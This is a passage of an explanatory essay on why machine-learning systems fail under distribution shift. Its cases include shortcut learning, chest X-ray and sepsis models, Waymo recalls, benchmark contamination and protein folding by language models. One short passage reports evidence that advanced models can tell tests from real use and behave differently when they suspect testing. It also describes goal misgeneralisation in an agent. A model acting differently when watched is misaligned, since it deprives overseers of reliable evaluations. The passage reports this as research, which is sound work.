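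Some evidence suggests that more training data helps. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models on objects whose outlines had been reduced to fragments. Models began to approach human performance only when their training sets reached about five billion examples. People recognise objects more easily when the fragments point along the outline, and the same effect grew stronger in models as their training sets grew. The results from the 200 networks show that weakness with silhouettes is widespread, but more training data might reduce it.

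Silhouettes also test only part of what people mean by shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that internal contours, shading and shadows convey shape too, especially from unusual viewpoints. Texture often carries useful information that a network would lose by ignoring it. Doshi (2025) found that models' scores on a test of overall configuration predicted their performance on other tests that depend on shape, including resistance to visual noise. Doshi recommended designs that combine local texture with global shape over designs that favour one.

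### When seeing more makes the wrong rule easier to learn

In language models, the tempting cue may be in the model's own output. Writing out intermediate steps greatly reduced the data that small transformers needed in the experiments on lookup tables, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that those steps can also offer shortcuts.

A model that uses chain of thought writes all its steps into one growing text and can read all of it before choosing each new token. A recursive language model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1) in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of every result, the recursive model opens one text for the square and, inside that, another for the doubling. The doubling returns 4. The square of 4 is 16, which becomes 6, and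 adding 1 gives 7. While the recursive model is squaring 4, the text it can read doesn't include the addition that comes later, whereas a chain-of-thought model does the same steps with the whole problem and all its earlier work in the text.

Yang and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers of both kinds on the same computations. On new expressions of the usual kind, the recursive models needed fewer training examples, but the chain-of-thought models caught up once they had enough. The researchers then limited training to computations whose full written record was no longer than 595 tokens, and tested longer ones:

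| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit would score about 10%.

A collapse on long records could have many causes, so the researchers planted shortcuts and checked whether the models used them. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and in 92.7% of the test cases the model gave the planted value as its answer. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3%. Across six such shortcuts, chain-of-thought models scored between 0.3% and 14.7% after the shortcut stopped working, and recursive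 models scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

The paper explains this with an idealised learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training examples. Let L be the length of the true rule in bits and n the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error on further inputs from the training distribution is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is below 0.7% with 99% confidence. A more general learner might need twice as many bits to express the same rule, which would raise the limit only to 1.4%. Letting a learner see more and consider more kinds of rule therefore raises the error limit only slightly within the training distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate a recursive one with similarly modest overhead.

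However, the guarantee covers any short rule that fits the training examples, including a wrong one. Suppose the learner must accept only strings that consist of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that compares the lengths of the blocks. If it is, the learner chooses the list and wrongly rejects 000111.

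The paper proves a more specific result for recursive problems. Suppose a learner that reads the whole record finds a rule shorter than any rule that fits the training data from the subproblem alone. Then it answers at least one subproblem correctly inside a training record but wrongly in isolation. If it answered every subproblem in the training records correctly in isolation, its rule would fit the training data from the subproblem alone, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does.

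Yang and colleagues conclude that "coverage can hurt", but by coverage they mean the range of information and rules available to the learner, not context coverage. Training on more varied contexts did not cause the failures. Records in which the planted value differed from the answer would have been evidence against the shortcut.

Hiding irrelevant text also requires knowing which text is irrelevant. In these experiments, the structure of the expression determined which text was irrelevant. In a long contract, a definition on page 3 may change the meaning of a clause on page 40, and a model that reads the clause in isolation will miss the change. Isolating a subproblem also doesn't help when the subproblem itself is new. The recursive models fell to 76.4% on the longest records, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

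### A bound that assumes the shortcut

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a broader claim about language models that learn from rewards for correct final answers. They argue that more data of the same kind may never repair such a model's reasoning, because its error depends on "semantic coverage", written η, and not on the number of examples. They explain η as the share of the reasoning space in which the training shortcuts still work. Their bound is

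error on new inputs ≥ (1 − η) × δ

where δ now stands for the least average error in the region where the shortcut fails.

In the derivation, we first write the model's prediction as a function of the shortcut alone. We then divide the new inputs into a share η on which the shortcut agrees with correct reasoning and a share 1 − η on which it does not. Finally, we drop the first group's error, which cannot be negative, and count an error of at least δ for each input in the second group.

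The bound holds for the animals. If the ground gives the right answer in 70% of new photographs, a network that looks only at the ground is wrong in the other 30%. But this follows almost entirely from the first step. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples because the proof has already fixed the model's rule, whatever the training data contained. The bound is therefore no evidence that more data would leave the rule unchanged.

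Another theorem in the paper is meant to explain why training leads to the shortcut. It assumes that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the real reasoning, and that the real reasoning doesn't help predict training rewards once the shortcut is known. The second assumption holds for the original cow photographs, which contain no exceptions. It fails if there are even rare exceptions, and then the amount of data matters again. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an animal on the wrong ground, a set of 500 will more likely than not contain no exceptions, while a set of a million will contain about 1,000. The only part of the claim that still holds is the point about hospitals with zero weight, that a larger sample from a source that never separates two rules will not separate them either.

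The experiments are more useful than the bound, although they never measure η. Chen and colleagues tested models on 472 mathematics problems, both with the usual rules and with an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. They compared models trained with rewards for final answers to models trained with checks on each step. With rewards for answers alone, a model with seven billion parameters scored 79.2% under the usual rules and 43.6% under altered ones. With checks on each step, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other small models showed the same pattern, which suggests that checking each step helps a model follow an unfamiliar rule.

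The paper is less convincing on model size. The drop was larger for the seven-billion-parameter model than for a related three-billion-parameter one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But the bigger model was also more accurate under the altered rules, at 43.6% against 38.1%. Its drop was larger because it outscored the smaller model by even more under the usual rules.

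### The same ambiguity in goals

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions, and one set of rewards can fit several goals, just as one set of labels can fit several rules. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

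They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. The tumour networks only became less accurate at a new hospital, whereas the CoinRun agent competently pursued something its developers had not intended, which could do more harm in a system with real power to act. Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. Because the set of levels was very large, that 2% still contained many exceptions, probably too many to memorise as easily as ten photographs.

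Reward training can also select among behaviours a language model has already learned. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate a mixture of policies, each of which answered questions with certain labels and refused questions with others. They then rewarded correct answers on some of the labels. This moved the model towards the policy that received the most reward on those labels, and the model adopted that policy's refusals as well as its answers.

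In the simplest version of the experiment, questions labelled A and B differed only in the label. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero. The model could still have answered the B questions, but the reward had selected a policy of refusing them.

Two further experiments represent shifts that a developer might face, one in task coverage and one over time. In the first, six labels stood for six kinds of task. After training on three of them, the model answered about 60% of those questions correctly and refused the rest. In the second, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 and then from 2026 improved performance on each of those years, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This experiment shows how regular retraining on recent tasks, a natural remedy for distribution shift, could keep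 improving performance on past tasks without improving it on the tasks that come next.

In the researchers' mathematical model of the process, when two policies earn the same reward in training and no policy earns more, the one that started with more weight gains weight relative to the other. Because their rewards are equal, the starting weights determine which policy is favoured, much as the random seed did for D'Amour's image classifiers.

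These experiments are small and artificial. Most used a model with one billion parameters and multiple-choice science questions, although the two-label result also held for a model with 27 billion. The first stage of training was designed to produce the failure. No policy in the mixture answered questions from 2027, so the zero for that year was expected. Barzdukas and colleagues present their results as existence proofs and do not estimate how often ordinary training creates such policies.

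The labels stand in for differences that a capable model could notice without being told. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that the most advanced models can tell artificial tests from real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute also described a model that often suspected it was being tested. Good behaviour in tests may therefore not carry over to real use.

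## Missing contexts in hospitals, on roads and in image recognition

A laboratory experiment can isolate a single gap in training, but several circumstances usually change at once when a system goes into use. Its developers then have to work out which change caused the errors. Image recognition is the simplest case because researchers could choose what was new about the test photographs.

### New photographs of familiar objects

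In the 2010s, the standard benchmark for image classifiers was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a second test set, now called ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were significantly less accurate on the new set, though they would have scored about the same on both if it had reproduced the original distribution.

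The drop is more likely to have happened because the new photographs differed slightly from the old ones, despite the effort to match them, than because developers had spent years choosing models that happened to suit the old test images. The latest models had the most opportunity for such tuning, so they should have lost the most accuracy if it were the cause, but they lost the least. Progress on the benchmark was real, since the ranking of models barely changed and each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new one.

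ObjectNet, another test set, was designed to differ from ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes how paid online workers used a mobile app to photograph objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so only the circumstances of those objects were new. The best models of the time scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

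Unusual angles were only part of the cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) tested models on images cropped to the objects alone, and accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. ImageNet photographs are less cluttered, so the models had little practice at finding an object among others. A revised version of the analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), estimates that even with the full 30-point gain, a gap of at least 15 points remains. It attributes ObjectNet's difficulty to a wider range of viewpoints, rotations, partly hidden objects and individual examples of each category. These figures describe the classifiers of their time and don't show how current ones perform.

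### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows that a network can score well on a test for the wrong reasons. They trained their best network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital. It detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

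Reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, the two training hospitals. AUROC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients. In about 73% of these pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

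A network can easily learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training hospitals. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

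| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC, both training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score at those hospitals rose and its Indiana score fell. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

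The network scored 0.931 on pooled patients from its two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital, and the pooled score overstated its ability to recognise pneumonia.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish the two departments' X-rays without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the make of scanner to help predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference in the images only when they inspected them by hand.

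Models built during the pandemic also had this problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training but poor on other sources. It points to differences in X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. Time may have been the new context, since collection of the second set continued for almost a year after the first had ended, although the two periods overlapped. The researchers also redrew the original training set 200 times to examine how much the result depended on which patients were in it.

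### A sepsis alarm that held up, with local tuning

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff of patients at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several external validations, including one by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, found that it performed poorly. Its AUROC in such studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

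*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but a doctor who has ordered them often already suspects an infection, so the alarm adds little. Epic had also tested the model against labels that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis. The model also used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes.

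Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using scores that it had produced during real care:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
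| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began before the model could give a reliable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and performance held up by that measure. The new version also beat the old one at all four health systems. Each had first fine-tuned the model on its own records, so the study cannot show how well it would work in a hospital without fine-tuning.

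At Michigan, staff would have to set the model's cut-off at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases. With Emory's cut-off of 37, they would catch fewer. Similarly, the edema detector described earlier missed nearly all cases at a new hospital with its old cut-off. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. The two lowest AUROCs came from referral centres with more complex patients, where fewer than half the sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

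Even with good ranking, staff would have received many false alarms. They would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### The stated limits of a driverless car

A driverless car has an operational design domain, a formal statement of the conditions under which it may drive itself, such as particular areas, roads, speeds and weather. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a "Level 4" vehicle handles all the driving within these limits and must manage failures by stopping safely.

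Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, classes its robotaxis as Level 4. One of the first three permits that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved for public use let Waymo operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph and in rain and light fog. These limits specify only a few circumstances, and a car can stay within them and still meet a school bus loading children on a clear morning or a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. Waymo has to ensure that its cars can handle whatever occurs within these limits, but in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly met situations there that they handled badly.

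### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus but then drove on too early. Waymo traced the cause to a software release of August 20, 2025, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and moved the car on.

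The car had therefore recognised the bus. It failed because two reasonable rules conflicted in a situation that the changed predictions had made more common. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and reported that no collisions had occurred.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

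One of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

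### Floods and dark traffic lights

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Here too the car detected the hazard, water that might be too deep, but it slowed instead of stopping. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that no one was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

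On December 20, 2025, a power cut affecting nearly a third of San Francisco exposed a gap that testing one car at a time could easily miss. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended service in the area.

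Single dark traffic signals were familiar, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages, but hundreds of signals failing together was a new context for the fleet and the people supporting it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that stalled robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake or during a fire. In response, Waymo planned to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

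### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction zones caused the most persistent trouble. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, installed new software in June and began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

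Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Another car briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. At the end of the month it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over failures to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

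The cars were on familiar roads, in a state where Waymo had held permission to test since 2014, but they encountered unfamiliar temporary arrangements of cones, signs or police vehicles. No map made in advance can show all of these.

### Why average safety gave little warning

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers quotes beside the recalls. A car with a low crash rate can still mishandle rare situations. If a situation arises on one trip in 1,000 and the car mishandles it half the time, its overall success rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Such failures may not appear in crash statistics at all, since Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents covered by its 2025 recall or the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. The low crash rate is much stronger evidence about the danger of riding in or driving near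 these cars on a typical trip than about how they behave around a road crew.

Human drivers break the same rules, as the five other vehicles in Austin did. But robotaxis in a fleet share software, so several can make the same error at about the same time. Five entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. If one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, any car with the same software may misread it too, while one human driver's mistake is weak evidence of how other drivers will read the cones.

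A system's confidence is often a poor guide to these gaps. Zech and colleagues compared the risks their networks predicted with the disease rates in the data. For a well-calibrated model, the two rise together with a slope of 1. The network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH patients had a slope of 0.047, so the real risk rose about a twentieth as fast as the predicted risk. The network trained on NIH patients and tested at Mount Sinai had a slope of 10.4. A doctor who saw only the predicted risk could not tell that it now corresponded to a different real risk.

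A car relies on the same self-assessment to determine when to request help from a person. If it does not recognise a construction zone, it will not request help before entering. The Austin car did request help, but received a wrong answer.

### Monitoring, local testing and narrower use

Operators can monitor a system in use and correct the errors they find. Monitoring exposed the school-bus fault fairly quickly. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22, 2025, engineers identified the cause in October, and the corrected software reached the last car on November 17. In those eight weeks the cars received 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. With this approach, some failures happen in public before operators can correct them, and the later incidents show that monitoring has to continue after a repair.

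It also requires a way to learn what the right action was. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles, which made violations easy to document. Hospitals have no equally simple record of sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert can prompt those orders, which helps the case count as sepsis and makes the alert appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model came into use, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

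Local revalidation means testing the system on recent cases from the place where it will work, ideally before anyone relies on it. It can reveal a wrong cut-off before patients are harmed, but it is slow when the condition is rare. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, so collecting 100 cases would take about 5,600 visits. Using fewer cases makes the result less precise. The Indiana X-rays included 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUROC ran from 0.745 to 0.885, too wide to distinguish a mediocre detector from a fairly good one. Small hospitals face this problem most often. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them locally.

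For cars, the equivalent is staged testing. Waymo enters new areas through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). An update can make an earlier test out of date, even in a place where the cars have driven often. The school-bus behaviour, for example, appeared only with the August 2025 release, although the feature behind it was older.

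The fastest response is to stop using the system where it is known to fail. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. This narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent fix. The freeway suspension did the same on a larger scale, removing a service offered in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

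Restrictions work best when the operator can identify the dangerous context in advance. Weather forecasts can flag likely floods, and road agencies can publish planned closures, but a police officer may stop traffic anywhere. Some restrictions also withdraw help from people who need it. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its model's scores in a patient's first hour if a standard blood count is not yet available, because early scores proved unreliable without one. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases began in that period, so the rule left those patients without a usable warning.

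## Where language models are strong and where they are uneven

The developers of a chest X-ray network can list the hospitals that supplied its images, so they know when a hospital is new to the network. Outsiders cannot do the same for a leading language model, because companies train these models on much of the public internet, plus material they license or generate, and publish little about what the training data includes. A researcher may write a test question from scratch without knowing that the model has already trained on a very similar one.

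### Questions a model has met before

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. Its effect on a score is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that a share c of the questions leaked, that the model answers all of those from memory, and that it can solve a share a of fresh questions of the same difficulty. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)a

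If 40% of a test's questions leaked into the training data and the model can solve half of the fresh ones, it scores 70% instead of 50%, assuming it answers every leaked question correctly. The leak adds c(1 − a) to the score, where c is the share of questions that leaked and a is the model's accuracy on fresh questions. This gain shrinks as the model improves, so a model that can solve 95% of fresh questions gains only two points from the same leak. A small gap between scores on old and fresh questions is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's training data were clean, though contamination also distorts its score less.

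Researchers can look for contamination by altering the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school word problems from a standard test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models of the time generally scored lower when the numbers changed. The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, partly because models used the irrelevant details in their calculations, for example by subtracting the five smaller kiwis.

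A fall like that can have several causes. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant clause can mislead a model even if it has never trained on the original problem. Chen and colleagues altered the rules of arithmetic and found that the training method matters too, though they tested models much smaller than those companies now sell.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model predicted a molecular property or recalled a published value. A model that estimates a compound's melting point should come close to the published value, but repeated matches to the last decimal place suggest recall. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) describes an audit of 22 frontier models, the most advanced of their time, for this kind of verbatim retrieval across 12 tests of molecular properties.

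Another approach is to test models on material that appeared after their training ended. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. However, recent material may not have new content, since a question written this year may closely resemble one from ten years ago. Such tests also go out of date, because the next model may train on them.

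Test designers can keep their questions private, but a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question put to it. Chollet and colleagues therefore keep two sets of 120 tasks for their grid puzzles. They test commercial models on one set, which they call "semi-private" because it carries some risk of leakage, and keep the other fully private. Even full privacy may not be enough if the private tasks closely resemble public ones, because a model that has practised extensively on the public tasks is then prepared for the private ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with their own puzzles.

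*Alien Biology* proposes a more radical option, which is to test AI systems on an invented biology whose details they can learn only by investigating it. Since only the facts are new, success would show that a model can apply familiar, general methods of reasoning to unfamiliar material.

### Knowledge coverage and checkable answers

Reasoning systems are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that the performance of these systems depends fundamentally on what the underlying model knows, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. They also argued that developers can already automate a kind of task reliably, without new science, if the training data covers enough of the subject and the task provides feedback that can be checked.

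Programming meets both conditions, because public code is plentiful and developers can check a program by running tests. They can reward a model for code that works, and the model can later run its own code, read the error message and try again. Competition mathematics, another of their examples, also meets both conditions. Success in these fields therefore can't show which condition matters more.

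Meeting the two conditions is meant to be enough for automation. The claim that knowledge coverage limits current reasoning is stronger, and it is harder to test than it first appears. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning systems can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know if they are grounded in the broader field, but do not say how far removed a task may be.

A model can also store a fact and still fail to recall it. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university, which found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that models could not recall directly. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the training data lacked the fact, and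 earlier results of this kind may have counted failures of recall as gaps in coverage.

### Folding proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the chain is difficult, and the best-known system for it, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is specialised for that task. In late 2026, general-purpose language models began to look good at protein tasks too, and some commentators declared specialised models obsolete.

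In December, Ouyang disagreed in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, which tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins the way a human expert would. The controls were stricter than those in the popular demonstrations and included monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of memorisation. Ouyang concluded that the ability came from recall.

Ouyang was responding in part to a recent comparison in which frontier models beat the best automated methods from the early years of CASP, a contest where researchers predict protein shapes before the answers are public. The answers to those early contests have now been public for many years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

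Monitoring written reasoning can catch a model that identifies a protein and then describes its known shape, but it can miss recall that leaves no trace in the text. Missing such recall would make a model look more like a reasoner than it is, so this error does not undermine Ouyang's conclusion. However, "recall" can mean either repeating a stored answer or applying patterns learned from many similar examples, which does complicate the conclusion.

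Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, offers evidence about both the strengths and the unevenness of language models. Tu asked whether the models had learned from databases of protein sequences or only from writing about proteins. Testing them on famous proteins could not answer this, because scientific papers print those sequences. Tu therefore chose 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families whose function is unknown. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it.

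Tu cut each protein at five points, asked a model to continue the chain, and scored the first amino acid it wrote. Tu then repeated the test on a copy of each protein with its amino acids shuffled. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a random guess is right 5% of the time, and a guess that favours common ones does better. Subtracting accuracy on the shuffled copy removes that advantage. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones.

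| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B, a protein specialist | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B, a protein specialist | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 |

Like the specialists, the latest Claude models did better on protein families with more known members. They could even predict proteins from families that no paper discusses. Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on protein sequences in bulk, and it is hard to see how else they could have learned this.

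Memorisation cannot explain all of the result. Tu and a collaborator added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that shared less than half of their sequence with any earlier relative. The latest Claude models still predicted them. Expert reasoning also seems an unlikely explanation, because Tu kept the models' thinking at its lowest setting. The models appear to have learned the regularities of protein sequences and applied them to new examples of a familiar kind, which is local generalisation in Chollet's sense. This ability still depends heavily on coverage.

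In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Yet GPT-6 Astra's gap on Tu's test was only 2.9 points, so the knowledge of sequences that Tu detected in Claude probably does not explain how the GPT-6 models designed proteins that bind. They may have drawn on written knowledge about proteins, which Tu deliberately excluded by choosing obscure families.

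Outside tools can supply coverage that a model lacks. In one project, Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running specialist design programs, guided by a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on which tools to use, what tends to go wrong and which scores to trust. Claude's contribution was to coordinate the work, and most of the knowledge of protein physics was in the programs.

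*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without them. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of several attempts. Both of Chollet and colleagues' conditions are relevant here, because the databases supply missing knowledge and an agent that cannot tell a good structure from a bad one lacks feedback for improving it.

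### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect all of Claude's training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by generating a dataset and training a small language model on it from scratch.

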